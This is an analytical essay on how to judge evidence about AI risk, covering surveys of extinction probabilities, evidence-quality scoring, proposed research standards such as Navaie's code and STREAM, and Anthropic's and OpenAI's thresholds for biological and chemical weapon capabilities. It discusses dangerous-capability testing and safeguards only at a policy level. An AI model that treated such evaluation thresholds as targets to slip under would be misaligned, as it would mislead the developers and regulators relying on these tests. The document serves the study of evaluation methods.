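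The same survey would score much higher as evidence of what AI researchers think. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This is direct evidence that serious concern extends well beyond a fringe, and the main doubt is whether the respondents are representative of AI researchers.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

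In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways to estimate such a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but there is no suitable group of past events for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from physical theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves subjective judgement, which they described as feelings dressed up as numbers.

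In their view, a good forecasting record doesn't make such judgements reliable, because skill with ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose real chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them will happen, in which case the forecaster will look excellent despite being wrong by a factor of ten. A record on other questions is very little help in deciding where the risk lies between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

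Narayanan and Kapoor also made the political argument that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They preferred policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) gives their case some support. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold but often unsubstantiated claims, including speculative calculations of tipping points. They think the futures these papers describe can be judged only as more or less plausible, since nobody can prove or disprove them. However, they ran their search in September 2024 and excluded blogs and books, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. Their review is therefore stronger evidence about the academic literature than about the best arguments for concern.

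Some defenders of subjective probabilities think a rough number is better than none. The blogger Scott Alexander argued a few months before the essay that a figure conveys more than a phrase such as "pretty unlikely", even with no model behind it. Figures do make communication clearer, since two people who both call a risk small may discover that one means 0.1% and the other 10%. But this does not show that either figure should determine a policy.

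A stronger reply is that governments cannot avoid judging how large the risk is. A government that adopts only the measures worth taking against a negligible risk is assuming that the high estimates are wrong, because those measures would probably be far too weak if the chance of extinction were really 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that every policy rests on some such assumption and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want costly restrictions. But where the burden should fall is a value judgment, and the unreliability of the estimates does not establish it.

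Carpenter and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think analysts can do better than a survey. They point out that assigning probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes, and nobody can write that list for frontier AI. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already makes insurers do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing radioactive caesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta.

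This would make it easier to see why one person's estimate differs from another's. Keeping the groups separate should also stop whoever writes a vivid scenario from deciding how likely it is. Underwriters have plenty of experience with property damage and business losses but no claims data on human extinction. Their estimates might raise the method score to 3, but the validation score would stay at 0.

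### Ignore it, widen the range or find better evidence?

Low pedigree scores can call for different responses. A decision-maker can reasonably ignore a number that measures the wrong thing, because no adjustment will make it measure the right one. But ignoring the survey's 5% doesn't mean believing the risk is zero. The decision-maker still has to weigh the arguments for and against the danger.

Widening the range is a suitable response to a weak empirical basis. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already reflected the small number of long tasks, and a cautious reader could widen it further to account for noise in the human completion times. An honest range for the probability of extinction might have to include both 0.12% and 20%. A range that wide can show a minister how imprecise the estimate is, but it will seldom help in choosing between two policies. Widening also does little to fix a weak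 proxy, since the whole interval may measure the wrong quantity.

Getting better evidence is the best option when it can be done in time. The novice trial gives a rough idea of what that would take. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a new trial would need about 250 people in each group, or around 500 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, based on a standard approximation. That is more than three times the size of the original trial, and the new one would have to use current models. An easier task would need fewer people because more of them would finish it, but it would be a poorer proxy for making a virus.

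Until such a trial is run, a regulator can still use a low score for method or proxy to judge which way the existing result is likely to be wrong. The novices used older models and had little training, so 1.42 is more likely to understate than to overstate the help available today. METR's horizon probably overstates what models can do in messy real work. There is no good reason to adjust the survey's figure in either direction.

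### The three profiles

| Evidence | Result | 95% interval | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice trial: success with AI relative to without | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| METR: 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Survey: mean probability of extinction or similar | 16% | About 14% to 18% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

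The survey's interval is a rough calculation that covers only sampling error. With a mean of 16% from about 1,300 people, the margin would be at most about two percentage points, however widely the answers varied between 0% and 100%. By this measure, the survey is easily the most precise of the three. It also has the weakest pedigree, because the answers are guesses, and asking another thousand researchers would narrow the interval without making those guesses better informed.

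For the other two results, the top of the interval is about 11 or 12 times the bottom, and each result has 9 of the 16 possible points, a strength of 0.56. Although these figures are similar, the separate scores suggest following up the novice result with a larger trial using current models, and the METR result with long tasks that have measured human times and more comparisons with real work.

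## Evidence standards proposed for AI safety research

A pedigree matrix has little authority if only one person uses it. Researchers have begun to propose shared standards for evidence on AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, was published in July 2026 and sets out a code of eight principles. Navaie writes that the code "can be seen as implementing a post-normal science approach for AI".

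### Eight principles, scored from 0 to 2

The Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA) applies to research claims about safety and does not certify any AI system as safe. Navaie thinks such certification is not achievable, because no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might do. The code is instead meant to produce a record that outsiders can inspect and challenge.

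For each principle, a paper scores 2 if it fully meets the standard, 1 if it partly meets it, and 0 if it shows no real sign of the practice. Scorers may use only the paper and the materials it links to, and they choose the lower score when in doubt. The table simplifies the requirements slightly. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.

| Principle | What earns a 2 |
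|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Enough code, data and test material for others to scrutinise the claim, or a documented reason for withholding it |
| 2. Full reporting | Failures reported alongside successes, conflicts of interest and privileged access declared, and a working way to correct errors |
| 3. Proportionate claims | Clear measures and baselines, with a robustness check that suits the size of the claim |
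| 4. Independent verification | Replication by a separate team, structured red-teaming by a third party, or a package that outsiders are using to test the claim |
| 5. Care of materials | Versioned, documented files with a permanent identifier and someone to maintain them |
| 6. Red-teaming | Systematic attacks based on a stated threat, with successes and failures reported |
| 7. Uncertainty accounting | A structured list of assumptions, unknowns and possible failures, with a statement of the remaining risk |
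| 8. Decision relevance | A statement of what the result does and does not imply, and of when decision-makers can rely on it |

The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in Navaie's list of duties, meaning the duty to label speculation and appoint devil's advocates, but it is decision relevance in the scoring rubric. The rubric's version is closer to Funtowicz and Ravetz's idea of quality because it concerns what the evidence is good enough for. However, a researcher who followed only the list of duties could score 0 on this principle.

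The code's requirements depend on the stakes. Exploratory ideas need little more than clear labels on conjecture, a short list of uncertainties and a declaration of interests. Empirical claims that steer research also need an analysis plan, full reporting and a replication package. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent or adversarial checking, and a claim that justifies releasing a model needs all eight principles. These four tiers closely follow the first post-normal prescription, since an experiment good enough to guide a research agenda may be too weak to support a release.

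Some material is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the code has a disclosure ladder with four levels. Researchers can publish everything, publish with passages removed, show the sensitive parts only to vetted outsiders, or announce that the material exists and release it later. A committee with named members must approve each restriction, record the reason and set a date or condition for reviewing it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to state what it was withholding from its logs of the Hugging Face breach, why, and when it would reconsider.

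### The code's first trials

As a pilot for a larger study, Navaie checked ten papers on alignment (making AI act as people intend) for five practices. Nine papers discussed their limitations in substance, and four reported worst-case or adversarial tests. Only one met the standard for disclosure, and only one the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its central claim. With no successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from zero to

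1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 27.8%

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That is probably right, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. Even if a quarter of all papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. Navaie also did the coding alone, and the test disadvantages new papers because they cannot cite later replications.

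Navaie then audited eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, against the full rubric. A second person independently scored three of them on all eight principles. The two scorers agreed on about 20 of the 24 pairs of scores, and their weighted kappa was 0.79. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The weighted version used here counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

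That is a good result, and the test of agreement was stricter than the one in the Dutch energy workshop. But the 24 pairs came from only three papers, and both scorers belonged to the same team. The audit shows that the rubric is usable, which is all Navaie claims for it. Later studies would have to test whether papers with higher scores hold up better.

The audit's summary does not match its table. According to the summary, independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. The table gives average scores, out of 2, of 0.75 for four papers on learning from human preferences, 0 for two on red-teaming and safety evaluation, 1 for one on the inner workings of models and 1 for one on robustness. The average for all eight papers is about 0.63.

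The codebook suggests an explanation. It gives a paper 1, which is half marks for independence, for strong internal checks even if no outsider has examined the work. It may therefore still be true that few or none of the eight had independent verification, in which case the fault lies in the rubric. The codebook even allows full marks for publishing a test package with an invitation and a clear protocol, whether or not anyone takes up the invitation, but the shorter version of the rubric requires evidence that someone has.

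Only full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero in every group. The zeros for uncertainty are surprising because nine out of ten papers in the pilot discussed their limitations. Navaie's explanation is that papers discuss limitations in prose but rarely list them in a structured register. But the codebook gives a score of 1 for an unstructured discussion of uncertainties, so prose alone should have scored above zero. The audit and the pilot used different samples, and the audited papers may have been worse at reporting uncertainty.

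### Who the "extended peers" are

Navaie's claim to be post-normal rests on precaution and on "extended peers", who take part through public audits, community critique and red-team exercises. Most people able to do this work would be specialists. They would add checks beyond those by a paper's authors and reviewers, but they are a much narrower group than Funtowicz and Ravetz's extended peer community.

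The code gives people other than researchers some role. Navaie says "affected communities" should be among those able to inspect and contest a safety claim, and a member of the public could presumably report an error through the correction channel. But by then the researchers have already chosen which harm to study, whom to treat as the likely attacker and what counts as success. A paper could score 2 on every principle even if the researchers never asked anyone outside the field whether they were studying the right question.

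The committees that approve restrictions also don't have to include a nonscientist. For the highest-stakes claims, Navaie models these committees on the institutional review boards that approve research on human subjects. US rules require such a board to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific. But the code's minimum is the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the subject.

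The code also settles a disputed value question in advance. Navaie would presume that any chance of catastrophic failure is unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Many people would agree, but a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover could reasonably accept some risk. Precaution is a defensible policy, but under a post-normal approach the affected parties would debate whether to adopt it, instead of having a code of research practice decide for them.

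### Reporting a test in full

Navaie's code covers research papers, but release decisions depend more on system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for how system cards report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, the model's results, the human baseline and the interpretation of the results.

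Some criteria address the vagueness Mowshowitz complained of in Anthropic's judgements. A developer should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A score of 60% or more is only slight evidence that the model has it, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory.

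In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven, which included giving an example question and saying what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, though they let the companies comment on the scores. The reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed.

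OpenAI did not explain how the format of a virology test might affect its comparison of o3 with its predecessor o1, and this omission hid a real improvement. It reported that both models scored 59% and stated that it had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's makers ran their recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

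STREAM serves the second post-normal prescription well because it gives readers most of what they would need to score a test's pedigree. It does not score pedigree itself, and McCaslin and colleagues say a report can comply even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and the standard has no role for people without expertise. But they do ask developers to report notable disagreements about what the results mean, which Funtowicz and Ravetz would welcome.

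### "Likely", "low confidence" and "very low certainty"

Governments rarely read individual test reports and instead rely on summaries of the whole field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the strength of evidence in ordinary words. It calls evidence on harms from AI-generated media robust now, while evidence on risks from future abilities relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Each section lists gaps for researchers to fill. An asterisk marks any reference published by a for-profit AI company or with most of its authors working at such companies. These asterisks are a crude but useful version of Funtowicz and Ravetz's check on persons.

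Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks, and that it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Their introduction gives no scale for these terms, so readers have to interpret how probable each outcome is meant to be. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

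The IPCC keeps probability separate from the strength of the evidence. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) explains that confidence is a qualitative rating and that authors should give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high.

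Under that rule, an assessment would not report the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers as the likelihood of human extinction, because limited evidence and low agreement would make confidence low at best. The assessment could still discuss the danger. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encourages describing improbable outcomes with severe or irreversible effects, in words if numbers are unavailable.

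Experts do not always use the scale as intended. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, a survey of experts from several disciplines, found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than others and followed it more often. Respondents also took likelihood terms to cover a wider range of probabilities when they were paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Readers evidently do not keep the two scales separate, although the guidance does.

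Medical guideline panels use another scheme, GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs of unpublished studies, or a mismatch between the evidence and the question (indirectness). It can also raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large.

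Under GRADE, the trial with 153 novices would start at high certainty. A panel would probably take off one level for indirectness, because the trial used old AI models and a harmless virus, and one or two for imprecision, because the interval is wide. The result would be low or very low certainty about how much today's models help. A pedigree matrix would raise similar doubts, but GRADE has firmer rules for turning them into a rating.

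GRADE is also closer to post-normal science in how it treats decisions. A panel rates the strength of its recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence and considers patients' values, and some panels include patients. It can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients may die without it. An AI regulator could likewise require safeguards while admitting that the evidence for them is weak.

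The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate to document consensus and disagreement among scientists. The IPCC's rating of agreement would suit that task. The panel's 40 members broadly support the report, but none has to endorse every point, and a rating beside each finding would show where they differ. The panel could still add these ratings to its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

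### Asking what a model is for

A declaration of interests tells readers who paid for a study. Sensitivity auditing also asks what its sponsors and users wanted from it. Saltelli, Funtowicz and two colleagues proposed the method in 2012 for mathematical models used in policy. Their title, *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, much as they think some people use mathematics. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see which ones drive the result. The audit adds questions about the whole process, in seven rules:

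1. Check whether someone is using the model to persuade or confuse.
2. Hunt for assumptions, especially unstated ones.
3. Look for uncertainty that someone has played down or exaggerated to suit a purpose.
4. Find the assumptions that could overturn the result before a critic does.
5. Make the model open enough for others to reproduce its results.
6. Make sure the calculation answers the right question.
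7. Focus on the main conclusion and vary all the uncertain inputs together.

A Dutch case illustrates assumption-hunting. The national public health institute had estimated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, on top of about 110 from all causes. Researchers later found 35 assumptions behind the estimate. The most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had told the institute to assume. Saltelli and colleagues note that the most influential assumptions also had the lowest pedigree scores.

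Assessments of AI's biological risks often similarly assume that a model that answers biology questions well will be of real help in the laboratory. The novice trial gave some reason to doubt this assumption, and an auditor would list it first. The auditor would also ask why a developer had tested help for novices and not for trained biologists, and whether that choice made the model look safer.

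Sensitivity auditing, which Funtowicz helped to devise, meets all three post-normal prescriptions in principle. Members of the public can take part through juries, focus groups or interviews, and receive technical details in stages as they need them. In a study described by Saltelli and colleagues, analysts listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind a model of the costs of a possible nuclear accident. Stakeholders then largely rejected the model as a guide to policy because they found the assumptions implausible or contentious. A government that relied on the model would have faced the same objections later, though the rejection does not prove that the model was wrong. The method's weakness is that it has no overall score or pass mark, so two audits of one model could reach different verdicts.

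### Do checklists become box-ticking?

People can satisfy the wording of a checklist and ignore its purpose. Official guidelines recommend sensitivity analysis, for example, but Saltelli and colleagues call most of the sensitivity analyses published even in *Science* and *Nature* perfunctory. The analyses they had reviewed changed only one input at a time. A model with ten inputs, each either low or high, has 1,024 possible combinations. Changing one input at a time from a fixed starting point tests 11 of them, or about 1%, yet the analyst can truthfully report having done a sensitivity analysis.

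McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent this by asking narrow questions. Instead of asking how the developer built a test, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote the questions and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers. Navaie proposes seven safeguards:

- random audits of the materials behind a paper
- a lottery that selects some safety claims for independent checking
- digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to files
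- a public channel for reporting errors
- a public log of restrictions on disclosure
- minimum contents for red-team reports
- disclosure of any access that outsiders lack

The audits and the lottery are the strongest of these, because authors cannot write the results themselves. If auditors sampled 10% of papers, a laboratory with five hollow papers would have a 41% chance of being caught at least once, assuming the auditors recognised a hollow paper. A list of uncertainties is easier to fake. Navaie says an empty list would arouse suspicion, but a long list of harmless uncertainties might not.

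Navaie says the lottery stops laboratories from avoiding checks by presenting a strong claim as a lower-tier one, but it covers only the top two tiers, so a claim that its authors label as ordinary research never enters the draw. To close this loophole, someone other than the authors would have to assign the tier, and the code does not specify who.

Random audits also depend on journals, conferences and funders, which have little power over a system card that a company publishes on its own website. Navaie suggests that regulators could write the requirements into their rules. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do some of this work.

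Strict evidence standards can also help people who want to block a decision. Saltelli and colleagues recall a 2006 US proposal for stricter rules on government risk assessments, which one critic saw as an attempt to slow regulation down in the name of transparency. An AI company could insist that a regulator's evidence of danger meet all eight of Navaie's principles before any new rule takes effect. The tiers don't prevent this tactic, because the top tier covers claims that justify government decisions as well as claims that justify a release.

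## Dangerous-capability thresholds and the cost of error

How much evidence a company or regulator should demand depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. Dangerous-capability thresholds make the problem acute because someone has to decide from mixed test results whether to treat a model as dangerous.

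### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It has three premises:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

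Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work. In Rudner's example, people want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave acceptance to whoever has to act on it. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a scientist who accepted that it was safe would impose one standard of evidence on both uses.

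Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 4% before reporting it. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a further claim about it. Jeffrey seems right about that, since a forecaster can say 4% without concluding that 4% is the correct figure.

Heather Douglas's version, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), is harder to rebut because it concerns choices that scientists make before they calculate any probability. In one of Douglas's cases, on dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting borderline growths as cancer raises more false alarms but misses fewer real tumours. Any probability calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologist classified those growths.

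AI evaluations involve many borderline calls. A grader has to decide whether a weapons protocol with one wrong reagent counts as useful help, and a tester has to decide when to stop trying to draw out an ability. Jeffrey's division of labour, in which scientists report probabilities and others decide how to act on them, is still worth having, because a hospital and a developer face different consequences from an error but could both use the same probability. The people who report the probability would also have to publish their borderline calls. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a certain answer is not evidence for it. By that standard, a grader should not mark an answer down because a low score would permit a release.

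### The C/H rule

Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without them costs H. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, going without safeguards has an expected cost of p × H. Safeguards are therefore worth requiring when

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose two people agree on the evidence and estimate p at 4%. One thinks the harm would be 100 times as large as the cost of the safeguards, which makes C/H 1%, and would therefore require them. The other thinks the harm would be ten times as large, which makes C/H 10%, and would not. Further testing would end their disagreement only if it moved their estimate of p below 1% or above 10%.

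This simple version of the rule assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only a share r of the harm, the rule becomes p > C/(r × H). With safeguards that are half effective, the two cut-offs double to 2% and 20%. A third person with a C/H of 3% would favour perfect safeguards at a probability of 4%, but not half-effective ones, because their cut-off would rise from 3% to 6%.

C includes costs to people outside the company, such as researchers whose harmless questions a safeguard blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false positives. Anthropic still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Fewer false positives lower C, so a smaller probability of danger is enough to justify the remaining safeguards.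 The same change could let more harmful requests through, which would lower r and raise the cut-off.

H depends partly on how many people would try to misuse a model. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's announcement that it had stopped misuse that could have supported biological weapons. This is the company's own account and does not establish how close anyone came to a weapon, but it is a reason not to assume that nobody will try.

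### What a clean test record can rule out

Much of the evidence for safety is negative. Testers try n times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. If each attempt really has a chance q of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, provided the attempts are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

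The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty attempts with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300. Even 1% may be too high for a widely used model, since 1,000 serious attempts would then produce about ten successes.

Testers cannot substitute q for p in the C/H rule, because q is a bound on the success rate per attempt, while p is the probability that the model is dangerous at all. The cost of error still determines how small q must be to be reassuring, and therefore how many attempts the testers need to make.

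The assumption that test attempts are independent is the one most likely to fail in practice. If one tester sends 300 similar prompts and all fail for the same reason, they may provide little more evidence than a single failure. A second tester using a different technique could succeed immediately.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can apply safeguards only once someone shows that the model is dangerous, or apply them until someone rules the danger out. Each rule implies a ratio between the cost of the safeguards (C) and the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them (H). A developer that waits until it is 95% sure of danger is acting as if C/H were 95%, which would make the harm barely greater than the cost of the safeguards. A developer that keeps the safeguards until it is 95% sure of safety is acting as if C/H were 5%, which would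 make the harm 20 times that cost. Most people who favour the first rule for biological weapons would probably not defend the ratio it implies.

Anthropic followed the second rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger protections for models that had reached a threshold and for models it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one. The threshold here was the forerunner of CB-1. Its wording was similar, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

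Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, including acquiring a virus, and that its behaviour in sessions with expert testers was more concerning. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, also improved but did not come near the threshold.

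Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out. It therefore released the model with real-time classifiers, along with more than 100 security controls to prevent the model's theft. It kept the option of removing these protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, so the company applied its cautious rule to only one part of a broader threshold.

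The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had found this necessary, partly to get practice before the protections were essential. That was reasonable because, by Anthropic's account, the protections required a moderate amount of extra computing and produced false positives in a narrow range of traffic. Leaving the model unprotected also risked theft, which cannot be reversed, whereas Anthropic could switch off a classifier that proved unnecessary.

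### The higher threshold in 2026

By September 2026, there was little doubt that Anthropic's best models met the lower threshold, CB-1. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It was harder to judge whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The company decided that it had not, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

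This reasoning depends heavily on the judgement about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made "with some uncertainty". Before Opus 5.5 was released, the outside evaluator METR tested whether it could speed up AI research. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks, but it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Doubts about CB-2 had begun with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic placed it below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

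By then, the company had reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks changes to companies' documents, compares the two versions. The old threshold covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change alongside a new threshold for automating AI research.

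In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. The objection is a good one, because a model that let an existing team of experts work twice as fast could bring a weapon much closer without replacing any of them. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 comes close to what the old wording described.

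The evidence for the new threshold comes mainly from exercises with people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on the model's failure to offer strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in these exercises. The reviewers thought there were too few experts and that the testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability. They also noted that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May.

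In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In the main findings, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model. The estimate for Opus 5.5, seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants in a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought the task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

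These findings support different conclusions, and which matter most depends on how the threshold is worded. The estimate of time saved almost doubled, which would matter a great deal if the threshold were significant help from the model. Low feasibility and poor judgement matter more if the threshold is the model's ability to replace a leading specialist.

The sample is also small. Even if all 16 participants had worked alone and none had produced a feasible plan, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 3/16, or 19%. They worked in teams, so there were fewer than 16 independent attempts. The number of failures therefore adds little support for Anthropic's conclusion, which has to rest on the experts' judgment of why the plans were poor.

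### A step change

Mowshowitz accepted the decision on Mythos 5.2 and thought Anthropic's judgements usually lead to good decisions, but doubted the method. Each model improves a little on the last, and at some point people will notice a sudden jump. Mowshowitz was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Bottlenecks are a plausible cause of such a jump. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Opus 4 that making these weapons often involves one or more bottleneck steps. In a hypothetical project with five necessary steps, a model helps a team complete each of four steps 90% of the time and the fifth only 5% of the time, so the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.05). If the next model raises the fifth step to 90%, the project's success rate rises to 59%. Someone who extended the trend from earlier tests would have been badly wrong, even if all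 those tests were accurate.

A numerical threshold would make Anthropic's decisions easier to check, but it would not settle who bears the burden of proof. For AI research, the company's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of development that is attributable to AI. Mowshowitz disputes its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered this threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. The 1.9 estimate falls just short if someone has to show that the pace has doubled, but if the company has to rule out a doubling, it cannot do so with a range that extends to three. METR and Anthropic may also measure acceleration differently, so the comparison is only rough.

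### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two similar levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

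Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, OpenAI's measure help to novices against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline reveals gains that accumulate slowly, which a comparison with whatever is already on the market would miss. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 20% over the previous model. No model would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth would have multiplied the original chance by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

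OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under the C/H rule, a dangerous model does less additional harm if attackers can already use another one, so H falls and the case for safeguards weakens. Even if each company applies this reasoning correctly, the public can end up with several unguarded models.

### Who sets the ratio

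Companies now mostly set C/H, though not as an explicit ratio, by choosing the wording of each threshold, the tests for it and the amount of doubt they will tolerate. Legislators set a few of the terms, such as how large a catastrophe must be for the Illinois act to cover it. The public has no direct part in the choice.

A company's ratio can differ from society's even if its staff are sincere. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million and an attack would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $100 million through lawsuits and lost business. Society's ratio is 1% and the company's is 10%. With a 4% chance of danger, the company would rationally omit safeguards that society needs. A company that fears bad publicity may make the opposite error and block too much, because virologists and their future patients bear most of the resulting harm.

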